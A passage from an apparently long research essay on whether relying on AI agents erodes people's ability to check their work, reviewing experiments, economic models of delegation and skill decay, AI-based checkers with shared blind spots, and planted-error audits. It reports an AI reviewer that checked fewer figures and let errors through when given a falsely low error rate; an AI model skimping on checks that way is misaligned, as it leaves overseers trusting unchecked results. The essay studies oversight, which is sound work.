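Previous experience may also determine who benefits. Autor registered a trial, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, in which some lawyers got a tool that could draft and critique patent claims. It lasted three months and involved 133 lawyers at 11 American firms, according to the newsletter The Signal. On a final task without AI, lawyers who had used the tool did 0.32 standard deviations better than the rest. Senior lawyers who had used it were 0.45 ahead. Junior lawyers gained nothing on average, according to Yao, but more of them did well and more did badly.

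The people who already knew how to judge a patent claim became better lawyers by using AI, at least over three months. This is evidence against deskilling among experts who stay involved in the work. The split among the juniors is more worrying because an average would hide it. A firm could see no change in its trainees' average score while some learned faster than before and others learned very little.

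In another randomised trial, law students who used AI early on did better on later work, even when they no longer had it. The result surprised the researchers, according to *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, an American Arbitration Association interview with the law professor Daniel Schwarcz.

### Did the tests measure judging?

The argument's conclusion is about judging results, but most of these studies tested whether people could produce them:

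| People tested | Task without AI | Ability tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors in Poland | Find adenomas | Doing, and catching what software misses |
| School students in Turkey | Solve exam problems | Doing |
| Online participants | Solve fractions and answer reading questions | Doing |
| Programmers new to Trio | Explain, read and debug code | Partly judging |
| American undergraduates | Answer questions and write an essay | Mostly doing |
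| Customer-support workers | Answer customers | Doing |
| News readers | Tell real news from fake | Judging |

If people score worse at doing a task, that is a reason to suspect they would also score worse at judging its results, but one skill can decline without the other. For example, the undergraduates who learned more about gene editing may or may not have become better at spotting a false claim about it.

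The quiz for programmers comes closer than the other learning experiments to testing the skill of judging results. Shen and Tamkin chose debugging questions because people need that skill to notice when AI-written code is wrong, and code-reading questions because people need to understand such code before using it. The gap between the groups with and without AI was widest for debugging and narrowest for reading. Both groups had read plenty of code, but the group without AI had met more errors, which may explain the difference. If so, people who delegate may continue to follow what a program does but get worse at noticing where it fails. However, the comparison by question type was exploratory, since Shen and Tamkin had not planned it before the experiment.

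*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) directly tested people's ability to judge. Over four weeks, 67 people decided whether news headlines and their pictures were real or fake. In each session, they discussed some items with a chatbot that argued for the right answer, then judged new items alone. Accuracy rose by 21 percent while the chatbot was helping, but accuracy on the new items people judged alone fell by 15.3 percent between the start of the study and week 4.

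Participants also judged items alone before they talked to the chatbot, and those scores did not change significantly over the month. If the skill itself had eroded, as the argument predicts, those scores should have fallen too. Participants may instead have become less careful just after a chatbot had been giving them the answers, much as the people in the fractions experiments gave up sooner. Each person judged only four new items after each conversation, so a harder set could also have lowered the score.

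Even on the more hopeful reading, a month of discussing real and fake news with a chatbot that knew the answers did not make people measurably better at telling the two apart. The experiment also doesn't show what happens when people judge an AI's work, because the AI was doing the judging. Rani and colleagues removed the items it got wrong, so participants never had a reason to doubt it.

### From small trials to whole populations

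Fan argues that no existing study supports a claim that AI is making a whole population better or worse at judging results, because the studies that measure that ability are small and the large datasets measure something else.

In the controlled experiments, researchers remove the AI and test what people can do, but few experiments have more than 1,000 participants, and most participants are students or beginners. AI companies have records of millions of conversations, but these show what people asked for and received, not what they could later do alone. The records also come mainly from people who already have skills. Fan compared 670 American occupations and found that workers used AI for an average of 12 to 13 percent of the work in occupations that require a degree, and less than 1 percent in those that require little preparation.

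Pooling the small experiments would not solve the problem, because they tested different kinds of help and the effects ranged from clearly harmful to clearly beneficial. Many were also too small to be reliable. In a review of 56 studies that Fan cites, only 21 percent had enough participants to meet a minimum standard for detecting the effects they were testing for. Journals also tend to favor striking results, which distorts any average.

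A few online learning platforms have enough data and the tests needed to study this question. Fan describes one with records of 3.2 million interactions. After ChatGPT came out, students spent less time on the kinds of problems it could solve. Their scores rose on unsupervised work and fell on supervised tests of what they remembered. The platform did not randomly assign students to use ChatGPT, so other changes could have contributed. Whatever the cause, a school that looked only at the unsupervised work would have concluded that its students were learning more.

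## Why would sensible people stop checking, and can the decline feed on itself?

People who are able to check an AI's work may still sensibly decide not to. The labour official could spend an afternoon going through the agent's steps, only to find that the 8-point figure is right. If she skips the check and the figure is wrong, the council and future trainees suffer most of the harm, perhaps years later. Her choice depends on how often the agent is wrong, how long its mistakes take to find and how much of the harm falls on her.

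### When a check stops paying for itself

In one example from *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a mistake takes an average of 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair, and 600 to put right if it gets through. The first minute of checking has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding a mistake that is there, and finding it saves 590 minutes. That minute therefore saves, on average, 118 minutes multiplied by the error rate, so checking saves time overall only if more than 1 result in 118, or 0.85 percent, is wrong.

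Above that rate, the best amount of checking grows slowly. An agent that is wrong 10 percent of the time calls for about 12 minutes of checking, and one that is wrong 1 percent of the time calls for less than a minute. In both cases, 0.85 percent of the results are still wrong after checking, because at that point more checking is no longer worth the time. A better agent saves the checker time but doesn't make her results more accurate until it is so good that she should stop checking.

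This assumes that the checker counts all 600 minutes. Suppose the official expects only 60 of them to fall on her. The break-even error rate is then 5/(60 − 10), or 10 percent. If her agent is wrong 8 percent of the time, she will sensibly check nothing, and 8 percent of her results will be wrong, more than nine times as many as if all 600 minutes fell on her.

She may also misjudge how often the agent is wrong. If its error rate is more than 8.5 percent and she believes it is a tenth of that, she saves about 12 minutes per task at first but loses 33.5 minutes once the later damage is counted. The opposite mistake, believing the agent is ten times worse than it is, would lose her only about 7 minutes, so she should err towards distrust. To be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 0.85 percent, she would need to check 352 results in a row and find no errors, which would take 29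 years at one analysis a month.

### What the worker gains and what the employer gains

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, set out the conflict between the person who checks and the organisation that relies on the result. A worker chooses *d*, the probability of delegating a task to AI, and *s*, the effort spent checking if she does, both between 0 and 1. She gets the task right by hand with probability p_w, and the AI gets it right with probability p_a. If the AI is wrong, checking reveals this with probability φ(s), and she then redoes the task by hand. The probability of success is

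(1 − d)p_w + d·p_a + d(1 − p_a)φ(s)p_w

The first term covers tasks she does correctly herself, and the second covers tasks the AI does correctly. The third covers tasks in which the AI is wrong, she notices, and her own attempt succeeds.

In the default example, p_w is 0.75 and p_a is 0.65, so the worker is somewhat better than the AI. She gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12. Running the AI costs nothing, and checking costs the worker *s*. Doing the task by hand costs her C_w, which depends on her efficiency and is 3 here. The employer bears only a fraction ξ = 0.3 of her costs, for instance through pay.

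Doing the task by hand is worth 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 3 = 1.5 to her and 14 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 − 0.3 × 3 = 6.6 to her employer. Delegating it and checking nothing is worth 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1 to her and 14 × 0.65 − 12 × 0.35 = 4.9 to her employer. Delegating therefore roughly doubles the task's value to her and reduces its value to her employer by about a quarter.

Whether she checks depends on her checking ability, α, which runs from 0 to 1. With effort s, her chance of catching an error is φ(s) = 1 − 1/(1 + 2αs), so each extra bit of effort adds less than the one before. Catching an error gives her a 75 percent chance of turning a failure into a success, a gain of 14. Redoing the work takes away 3, so each catch is worth 14 × 0.75 − 3 = 7.5 on average. The AI is wrong 35 percent of the time, so catching every error would be worth 0.35 × 7.5 = 2.625 per task. The first bit of effort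 raises her chance of catching an error at a rate of 2α per unit, so it is worth 2α × 2.625 = 5.25α per unit. Each unit of effort lowers her payoff by 1, so if α is below 1/5.25, or about 0.19, she does better not to check at all.

| What the worker does | Chance of success | Worth to her | Worth to the employer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works by hand | 75% | 1.5 | 6.6 |
| Delegates, checks nothing (α below 0.19) | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
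| Delegates and checks (α = 0.3) | 70% | 3.2 | 6.1 |
| Delegates and checks (α = 1) | 80% | 3.9 | 8.4 |

At α = 1 she catches 56 percent of the AI's errors, and she and the AI do better together than either would alone. When α is between 0.19 and about 0.37, she does some checking, but the employer would be better off if she worked by hand. The worker makes the best choice for herself at every level of ability, and nobody in this example is lazy or misinformed.

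A more accurate AI can leave the employer worse off. Suppose an efficient worker has a manual cost of only 1 and a checking ability of 0.1. She gets 3.5 from doing the task by hand and 3.1 from delegating it, so she does it herself and the employer gets 7.2. If the AI's success rate rises from 65 to 70 percent, she gets 3.8 from delegating. She then delegates without checking, and the employer gets only 6.2 because the AI is still less accurate than she is.

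The switch is sudden because, for any given amount of checking, the worker's payoff changes in a straight line with *d*. She therefore does best to delegate everything or nothing, and a slight change in the AI or in her own ability can move her from one to the other. When Huang and colleagues add a small cost that rises faster as she delegates more, some workers delegate only part of their tasks, but the losses to the employer remain. The losses grow if workers overestimate the AI or have too little time to do the task by hand. Without that time, even a worker who would rather not delegate passes on the AI's work unread if she checks too poorly for checking to be worthwhile.

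All of this depends on the worker and employer having different stakes. If both gained and lost the same amounts and gave the worker's effort equal weight, access to AI could never hurt the employer, because the worker would delegate only when it was better for both. An employer can bring their stakes closer together, for instance by rewarding checks it can observe.

### How reliance and skill can push each other

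So far the worker's ability has stayed fixed. In Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, it changes with use. Two quantities describe a person who faces similar tasks again and again. Skill, θ, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best possible work. Reliance, *p*, is the share of tasks the person hands to an AI of skill θ_a. They change over time as follows:

dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

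dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θ_a)²]

In the first equation, the square bracket combines the effects of practice and lack of practice. Practice raises skill in proportion to the share of tasks the person still does and the room left for improvement. Lack of practice lowers skill in proportion to the share handed over and the skill left to lose, and Δ sets the strength of this decay. In the second equation, (1 − θ)² measures how far the person's work falls short of the best possible, and (1 − θ_a)² does the same for the AI. Reliance grows when the AI's work is better and shrinks when the person's is better, and κ sets how fast it changes. The factors in front of the brackets keep both skill and reliance between 0 and 1.

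Almost everyone in this model ends up with either full skill and no reliance on AI or no skill and complete reliance. The tipping point between these outcomes, called a saddle, is where both reliance and skill stop changing. Reliance stops changing when the person's skill θ equals the AI's skill θ_a. At that level, skill stops changing when practice and decay cancel out, which happens when reliance p equals (1 − θ_a)/(1 − θ_a + Δθ_a). With decay strength Δ = 2, the tipping point is at p = 0.5/1.5 ≈ 0.33 for an AI of skill 0.5 and p = 0.2/1.8 ≈ 0.11 for an AI of skill 0.8.

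A boundary runs through the tipping point and divides the starting points that lead to full skill from those that lead to none. It slopes upwards, so the less skilled people are at the start, the less they can rely on the AI and still reach full skill. Suppose the AI's skill is 0.5, Δ is 2, κ is 3, and two people start with skill 0.4. One begins by handing over 20 percent of her tasks. Solving the equations shows that her reliance rises to about 25 percent, but she practises enough to overtake the AI, after which she relies on it less and less. The other begins by handing over 30 percent. His skill climbs to about 0.43, stalls below the AI's and then falls, while his reliance keeps rising.

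If the first person has an AI of skill 0.8 instead, she ends up like the second. Her reliance now starts to shrink only once her skill passes 0.8, and before then it rises so far that she stops getting the practice she needs to reach that level. A better AI therefore widens the range of starting points that lead to low skill. Anyone who starts out less skilled than the AI can do better work with it at first, but Huang and Vishnoi prove that after some point she always does worse than if she had never had it. In their simulations, that point can come much later when the AI is better, so the problem stays hidden for longer.

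They did not fit the model to real people, and the only data they ran through it were made up to show how a fit would work. The numbers 0.33 and 0.11 therefore don't measure how much of her work a real programmer can safely hand over. The model also assumes that with practice alone, anyone eventually reaches perfect skill and so surpasses any imperfect AI. If people stopped improving before they reached the AI's skill level, those who relied on it completely would produce better work.

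Another assumption is that people learn nothing from work they hand over, but the customer-support workers kept some of their improvement when the system went down. When Huang and Vishnoi add learning from the AI's output, the low end state rises. If that learning is as strong as the decay, people settle at half the AI's skill instead of at zero. Researchers could test the idea by occasionally giving people random tasks without AI and checking whether the skills of those who initially relied on it more diverge from those of otherwise similar people.

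Neither model alone shows that checking declines, because checking ability never changes in the first and nobody checks anything in the second. But suppose checking ability fades along with the skill of doing the task, and a worker slides from α = 1 to below 0.19 in the earlier example. The value to her employer falls from 8.4 to 4.9, but the value to her falls only from 3.9 to 3.1. That is still more than the 1.5 she would get from working by hand, so she has no self-interested reason to start practising again, and the decline would sustain itself. This depends on people getting worse at checking as they get worse at doing the task, which the experiments on skill have barely tested.

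### Fewer juniors now, fewer experts later

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (February 2026), Catalini, Hui and Wu apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. They expect the cost of having AI carry out a task to keep falling as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of checking the result stays tied to human time. AI will then do more and more work that people can't afford to check. Firms will use the unchecked work anyway, because they keep the gains while others bear much of the harm.

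Greater output makes undetected errors a bigger problem only if errors become rarer more slowly than output grows, or if the remaining errors do more damage. Suppose a department's reviewers can read 50 reports a week. If agents write 50 reports and 5 percent are wrong, the reviewers read them all. If agents write 500 with the same error rate, 450 go unread, and 22 or 23 of those are wrong. But if the error rate has fallen to 0.5 percent, the 500 reports include only two or three wrong ones, no more than the original 50 did.

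Catalini and colleagues also think that the supply of checkers will shrink, partly because, as Brookings said, beginners lose the routine work they learn from. They call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They add that experienced staff turn what they know into training data for the systems that replace them. The argument about beginners rests on the assumptions that routine work is how people become experts and that nothing takes its place. Catalini and colleagues suggest that practice on realistic AI-generated cases could replace it. They also cite a study of robotic surgery in which trainee surgeons got too little practice in the operating theatre and had to find unofficial ways to learn.

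The hiring data fit the first half of this story. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and others that found a 16 percent relative fall in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, while employment held steady or grew where they mainly use it to assist their own work. This makes AI a more likely cause than a general hiring slowdown, although occupations that are easy to automate may differ in other ways too.

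But a fall in the number of young workers takes years to reduce the number of experts. Suppose a profession takes on 100 juniors a year, 40 of whom become experts after ten years and then work for another thirty. It has 1,200 experts. If hiring falls permanently by 16 percent, the number of experts doesn't change for ten years. After fifteen it has fallen by less than 3 percent, and it takes forty years to drop to about 1,000. The hiring figures also don't measure what the juniors who still get jobs are learning. If they spend their days forwarding finished results, the profession could lose most of its ability to check them while its headcount barely changed.

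### Knowledge that people produce by accident

When a programmer works out why her system crashes and posts the answer online, she fixes her own problem and helps others who run into it later. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) ask what happens if an AI gives her the fix instead. She is better off, but she no longer posts an answer that others can use.

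In the paper's model, a good decision needs general knowledge, which everyone shares, and knowledge of the person's own situation. Effort to learn produces both, but people make the effort only to understand their own situations, because each person adds too little to general knowledge to affect her own results. AI advice provides the knowledge specific to each person's situation, so people make less effort and add less to general knowledge, which also goes out of date as the world changes.

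The stock of general knowledge is measured as precision, the inverse of how uncertain people are about the current state of the world. Suppose the stock is 4, a year's effort adds 1, and a year of change adds 0.05 to the uncertainty. Uncertainty at the start of the next year is 1/(4 + 1) + 0.05 = 0.25, so the stock stays at 4. If AI advice halves what people add each year, the stock would settle at about 2.9 if effort then stayed constant. But general knowledge makes knowledge of one's own situation useful, so as the stock falls, people gain less from learning. They then make even less effort, and the stock falls further.

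The stock of knowledge can spiral down to zero only if people respond strongly to incentives, with an elasticity of effort above 4. At that level, a 10 percent fall in the reward for learning cuts effort by more than a third, and a sufficiently accurate AI leads to collapse from any starting point. Below 4, any community that starts with some knowledge ends up with some, though the more accurate the AI is, the less knowledge remains. Acemoglu and colleagues derive the threshold of 4 mathematically and don't estimate the real elasticity. They also find that people's long-run welfare first rises and then falls as AI advice gets more accurate, and they discuss deliberately making the advice less precise so that people keep learning.

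They argue that AI can reduce shared knowledge, citing falling activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions in public, and on Wikipedia in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute. This supports the first step of the argument, but it doesn't show that the shared stock of knowledge has shrunk, because many of the missing questions may have been ones others had already answered.

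The basic model also assumes that AI adds nothing to general knowledge, but it already has in mathematics, where Claude Fable found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and Tao built a new explanation on it. Acemoglu and colleagues consider another version in which AI produces some general knowledge without human effort. They find that the stock of general knowledge then no longer falls to zero, but better advice still discourages learning as long as AI can't fully replace what people contribute.

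Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model treats everyone as the same kind of learner. Drawing on research into why humans live long past childbearing age, she points out that older people put much of their effort into passing on what they know. They do it for their dependants and apprentices, or for their reputation, rather than to solve their own problems, so AI advice that removes a novice's reason to learn doesn't remove theirs. If the model includes even a few such people, knowledge can no longer settle at zero.

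Robbins is right about the mathematics, but the floor could still be low. In the example above, if everyone else stopped learning and experienced people still added 0.1 a year, the stock would settle at about 1.4 instead of 4. She also takes the supply of experienced people for granted. If the missing-junior argument is right, there will be fewer of them in thirty years to play the grandmother's part.

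### What records of working time show

If human checking is the bottleneck, it should take up a large share of the time in AI-assisted work, and results from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, fit this well. When OpenAI announced the benchmark, it said that leading models could complete the tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo notes that in the paper behind the benchmark, the speedup from GPT-5 is between 1.12 and 1.39 times once an expert reviews every output and redoes the failures. Review time alone would limit the speedup to 3.6 times, even if every draft were perfect. GPT-5 is now an old model, and a better one would need fewer repairs, but that limit would rise only if people read the output faster or left some of it unread.

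The benchmark assumes that someone reviews everything, so it can't show how much people review when they have a choice. An experiment with management consultants comes closer to showing this. On a task the researchers picked because the AI handled it badly, consultants with AI finished faster than those without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Lijo points out that the model predicts this result for people who trust the AI too much. The same result would also be expected from people who judge the AI correctly but have little to lose from a mistake in an experiment. A study that varied the stakes, or told people the true error rate, could distinguish between these explanations.

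Huang and colleagues also apply their first model to real records from a radiologist who read 38 chest X-rays with and without AI. Success meant agreeing with an expert panel on all 14 possible findings. The radiologist alone succeeded in 44.7 percent of cases, the AI alone in 36.8 percent and the two together in 39.5 percent. They estimate from these results that the radiologist caught about 9 percent of the AI's errors and would do better without it.

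That estimate is very fragile. The percentages correspond to 17, 14 and 15 cases, so the 9 percent depends on a single X-ray. Huang and colleagues also left out cases in which the radiologist seemed to overrule a correct answer from the AI, because in their model checking never does harm. The radiologist took longer with AI than without, and Huang and colleagues found a time saving only by subtracting an allowance for reading the AI's output and entering results. They present the exercise as an illustration of how to use the model, not as a test of it.

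### If AI does the checking

All these arguments rest on the assumption that people do the checking, or at least that they would do it better than a machine. If AI systems become the better checkers, a person who has stopped checking may lose little, and the shortage of future experts matters less. AI could also make checking much quicker. In the example with 600-minute mistakes, suppose an AI checker cuts the effort of checking for a mistake from 5 minutes to the equivalent of 3 seconds. The break-even error rate then drops from 0.85 percent to less than 1 in 10,000, so nearly everything is worth checking. Even someone who bears only a small part of the damage would have little reason to skip the check.

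How well this works depends on whether the checker makes different mistakes from the system it checks. If an agent gets 100 results in 1,000 wrong and an AI checker independently misses a tenth of them, 10 errors remain. If a shared blind spot hides half the errors from the checker, it misses those 50 and a tenth of the rest, so 55 remain. Catalini and colleagues expect such shared blind spots and warn that AI checking will create false confidence. In some of the failed agent runs described earlier, checkers working from the same inputs as the worker repeated its wrong decision. A checker from a different developer, or one that has to produce a test anyone can rerun, should share fewer blind spots with the system it checks.

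AI checkers, like people, can skip checks when they expect few errors. Lijo had an AI reviewer compare short briefs with the company filings behind them and gave it an error rate for the drafts. Given the true rate, it let no wrong figures through. Given a rate ten times too low, it checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5 percent of briefs. The instructions had given it explicit costs to weigh. An employer could instead tell it to check every figure, but it is much harder to get people to follow that instruction at the end of a long day.

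An employer that wants to rely on an AI checker still needs someone to find out which errors it misses. Planted errors help because their locations are already known, but they may not resemble the mistakes that agents really make. To test the checker on real mistakes, experts would have to examine a sample of real work themselves. A few hundred cases can be enough for a common type of task, so a company might need only a small team that can still do the work, whereas before, everyone who signed off a result needed to be able to do it. The labour official could then leave the matching of records to the AI checker, but she would still have to tell it whether the council counts a trainee as employed when nobody knows what happened to him.

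## Which ways of working keep the ability to check?

To stay able to check an AI agent's work, people can take steps before it starts, while it works, after it delivers, and in the months between tasks. Nearly all of these steps take time, which is what people hoped to save by delegating.

### Before the agent starts

A long-standing idea is to make people think before they accept the AI's answer, for instance by having them decide on their own answer first, wait for the advice or ask for it. Researchers call these methods cognitive forcing functions. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested them with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates but keep the flavour. A simulated AI gave them advice that was right 75 percent of the time.

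When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice with a simple explanation picked the right ingredient to replace 8 percent of the time, and people with a forcing function did so 27 percent of the time. People without AI were right 49 percent of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice. Across all the questions, the two groups with AI did about equally well. People who liked a system more tended to do worse with it when it was wrong, so user ratings are a poor guide to which design to buy.

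Forcing doesn't always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy demanding thought. In the meal experiment, forcing made such people better at spotting the right ingredient but didn't significantly improve their full decisions.

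A more demanding version is to work on the whole task alone first. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to act as city councillors and decide whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had polluted. Participants read seven documents of varying reliability and wrote an essay, which earned points for valid arguments and for citing and assessing sources. They had either 10 or 30 minutes, and a chatbot was available for the first third of that time, all of it, the last third or none of it. The average scores were:

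| Time allowed | AI in the first third | AI throughout | AI in the last third | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 3.80 | 3.49 | 1.86 | 2.75 |
| 30 minutes | 4.51 | 4.71 | 5.77 | 5.76 |

People who had 10 minutes did worse if they started without the AI. Starting without it went better for people who had 30 minutes, although none of the differences in the 30-minute results was statistically significant by itself. People who had the AI throughout also remembered fewer of the documents than people who never had it. Those who got it at the end scored the same as people who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided, in some cases because they added opposing arguments that the AI had mentioned.

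This supports making a first attempt when there is time, but it doesn't show that a first attempt helps people catch errors. In their testing, Zhi and colleagues found no case where the chatbot misreported a document, so participants had few errors to catch.

A shorter version takes five minutes. Before running the agent, the labour official could write down how many people took the course, how many she expects the office to have lost touch with, and what size of effect would surprise her. If the agent then returned a job status for all 1,000 trainees, she would have a reason to ask how it had found everyone.

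She could also ask for a plan and approve it, but people approve plans without checking them too. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, and planted an error in three of the plans. Some participants had to pick a step and name the assumption behind it, some had to say what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, some did both, and some only clicked "Proceed".

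People who named assumptions accepted flawed work least often. Their advantage was significant over people who answered the what-if question, but not over people who just clicked. In the paper's adjusted analysis, they even had lower odds of an accurate verdict than the clickers. But the outcome may have been coded backwards in that analysis, because it also shows people judging flawed plans more accurately than sound ones, the reverse of the raw results. Naming an assumption takes little extra effort and may be worth trying, but the evidence for it is weak.

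A person can also keep some of the choices for herself. The official knows better than the agent what the council means by a job and who would make a fair comparison group. She could settle those two points in her request and tell the agent to stop and ask whenever it has to decide how to handle people missing from the data. She can do this only for choices she foresees, but a few choices often cause most of the disagreement between results. In the trading study described earlier, a single choice caused nearly all the disagreement about volume.

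### While the agent works

For choices she doesn't foresee, the official could have the agent record each assumption, the alternatives it rejected and how much each would change the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. An entry such as "no recorded status, counted as employed" should therefore come with an easy way to change the rule and rerun the analysis. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people became better at verifying and steering a data analysis when it was divided into subgoals and assumptions they could edit.

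Working in stages and checking each one takes more of the person's time. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) give an idea of how much in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. They watched 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company use the same AI agent for 30 minutes. The task, taken from a real hiring test for data scientists, was to build a model that predicts which employees will leave.

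The dataset didn't record who had left, as the instructions stated, so participants needed a stand-in for that information. Without guidance, the agent built the stand-in from the same data it then used for prediction. For example, it might label people with few meetings as likely leavers and then "predict" leaving from the number of meetings. Such a model can look more than 90 percent accurate but still be useless. Of the 15 participants who produced a trained model, 11 had one with this flaw, and none of those 11 noticed.

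Ma and colleagues sorted the sessions by whether they ended mainly in understanding or in a completed task. One participant declined to build anything and fits neither group:

| | Ended in understanding | Ended in completion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sessions | 7 | 12 |
| Experts in data science | 5 | 3 |
| Average completeness | 23% | 74% |
| Average validity | 62% | 52% |

Completeness is the share of the required parts that a person delivered. Validity measures how well the work handled the missing information and avoided faults like the circular one.

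Understanding was therefore associated with about 50 points less completed work and 10 points more validity. The validity gain is doubtful because the groups are tiny and someone who never trained a model could not lose marks for training it badly. Experts may also have worked slowly because they knew what to look for. The two non-experts in the first group asked the agent many questions, and one of them finished with nothing built. Job applicants had several days for this task, without AI, so the 30-minute limit probably exaggerates how much a careful start reduces completed work.

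Two participants delivered everything the task required and used AI to check the work. One had agents criticise each other, and the other asked AI whether the prototype met all the requirements. Neither participant discovered the circular model. The second check was unlikely to reveal it because none of the requirements covered that fault.

Participants also rated how involved they usually are on a five-level scale, from leaving everything to the agent to making every decision. On average, the less expert participants rated themselves about one level higher than the researchers observed, while the experts' ratings were close to what they did. If an employer asks its staff whether they stay involved, the people least able to spot a mistake will probably overstate their involvement.

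### After the result arrives

A simple way to make people slower to accept something is to have them write down why they accept it. In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), university students wrote a short proposal for a data analysis, and each received eight AI suggestions for improving it. Four suggestions were flawed; for instance, one recommended irrelevant data and another cited invented references. The main comparison covered 129 students, randomly assigned either to choose suggestions or to choose and justify each decision.

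Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65 percent of the flawed ones, while those who also had to justify their choices accepted 41 percent. Both groups accepted equally many sound suggestions. With justification, a typical student accepted one to two flawed suggestions instead of two to three. Many of the justifications were shallow, so the benefit may have come partly from slowing people down. Half of the suggestions were flawed, though, and someone who sees only one flawed suggestion in a hundred may soon paste the same justification every time.

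Cues can also help reviewers decide where to look. The cues that improved physicians' scores in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* combined ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark with a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three AI models of different families. The trial tested both together, so it can't show which helped. A green light could do harm if all three models make the same mistake. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that, in experiments with a fictitious medical task, a warning can make people less likely to adopt an AI's bias.

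A better check is one that would fail if the result were wrong. The official could add an invented trainee with no job record to the enrolment file and have the agent rerun its code. If the number of people in work rises by one, she has found the rule that produced the 8 points. This takes a few minutes and needs no statistics, but she has to think of it. In the programming experiment described earlier, participants usually fixed a defect once they had produced evidence of it, but in about half of all attempts they never produced any. An AI from another developer could suggest ways the figure might be wrong, and she would not have to trust the suggestions because she could test them.

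She could also redo part of the work by hand, starting from the original files. If an error affects a share *f* of the records, a random sample of *n* records has a probability of about 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ of including at least one affected record. For a 95 percent chance of including one, she needs to sample 29 records if the error affects one in ten, and 299 if it affects one in a hundred. These figures hold only if she recognises the error when she sees it. Redoing records by hand also gives her practice that reading the agent's summary would not.

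Even when every record is correct, the method may be only one of 48 defensible options. Rerunning the analysis with the others shows which choices change the answer, so the official needs to look only at those. Gao and Xiao's work on published papers suggests that agents can do these reruns quickly and cheaply. But the reruns can't expose a mistake that all 48 analyses share.

Reviewers also need time to compare the text with the numbers. After the main task, Ma and colleagues had their participants review a notebook without AI. Seventy percent objected that the analysis left out people who didn't use the software under study, an omission the text disclosed. Nobody noticed that the text discussed what a negative correlation would mean when the correlation was practically zero (−0.005).

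### Planting errors to see who finds them

None of these practices measures how many errors an organisation's reviewers miss. Airports can measure what their security officers miss because their X-ray machines project stored images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of real luggage, usually in 1 to 4 percent of bags. The officer presses a button when she suspects a threat and learns immediately whether the image was planted. The planted images also address people's tendency to miss things they rarely see. Real bombs are so rare that without planted ones, officers would get almost no practice and no feedback.

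*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) examined how many planted images it takes to measure one officer's skill, using 1.2 million images that 728 officers had seen over four years at a European airport. About 100 images gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the differences between officers' scores came from real differences in skill rather than luck. This held as long as the images were hard enough for officers to miss more than a tenth of them. Officers with higher scores were also more likely to catch testers who tried to smuggle real prohibited items through.

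A reliability of 0.7 is enough for a first impression, but Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for the person. Under the formula they tested, a test *k* times as long as one with reliability *r* has reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), so going from 0.7 to 0.9 takes almost four times as many images, or about 390. At this airport, where 2.9 percent of bags got a planted image, an officer would have to screen more than 13,000 bags to see that many.

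Few people review AI work at that rate. If a reviewer reads 50 reports a week and 3 percent contain a planted error, she will take more than a year to see 100 of them. An employer can measure a whole team much sooner. If the team finds 60 of 100 planted errors, its true detection rate is probably between 50 and 70 percent.

That rate also gives an estimate of how many errors remain, provided real errors are about as hard to find as planted ones. Suppose the same team has found 30 real errors. If it finds real errors as often as planted ones, there were about 50 in total and 20 remain. If it finds only 30 percent of the real errors, there were 100 and 70 remain.

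Airports also have trouble making planted threats resemble real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 planted images and judged that 34 percent contained a visible artefact or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 percent when the machine projected the threat onto loose items in a tray and 8 percent when it used a bag. Officers might learn to spot the artefacts instead of the weapons. Reviewers of AI work could likewise learn the style of whoever writes the planted errors, so real mistakes agents have made are probably a better source. The employer also has to remove every planted error before the work goes out.

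### Practising without AI

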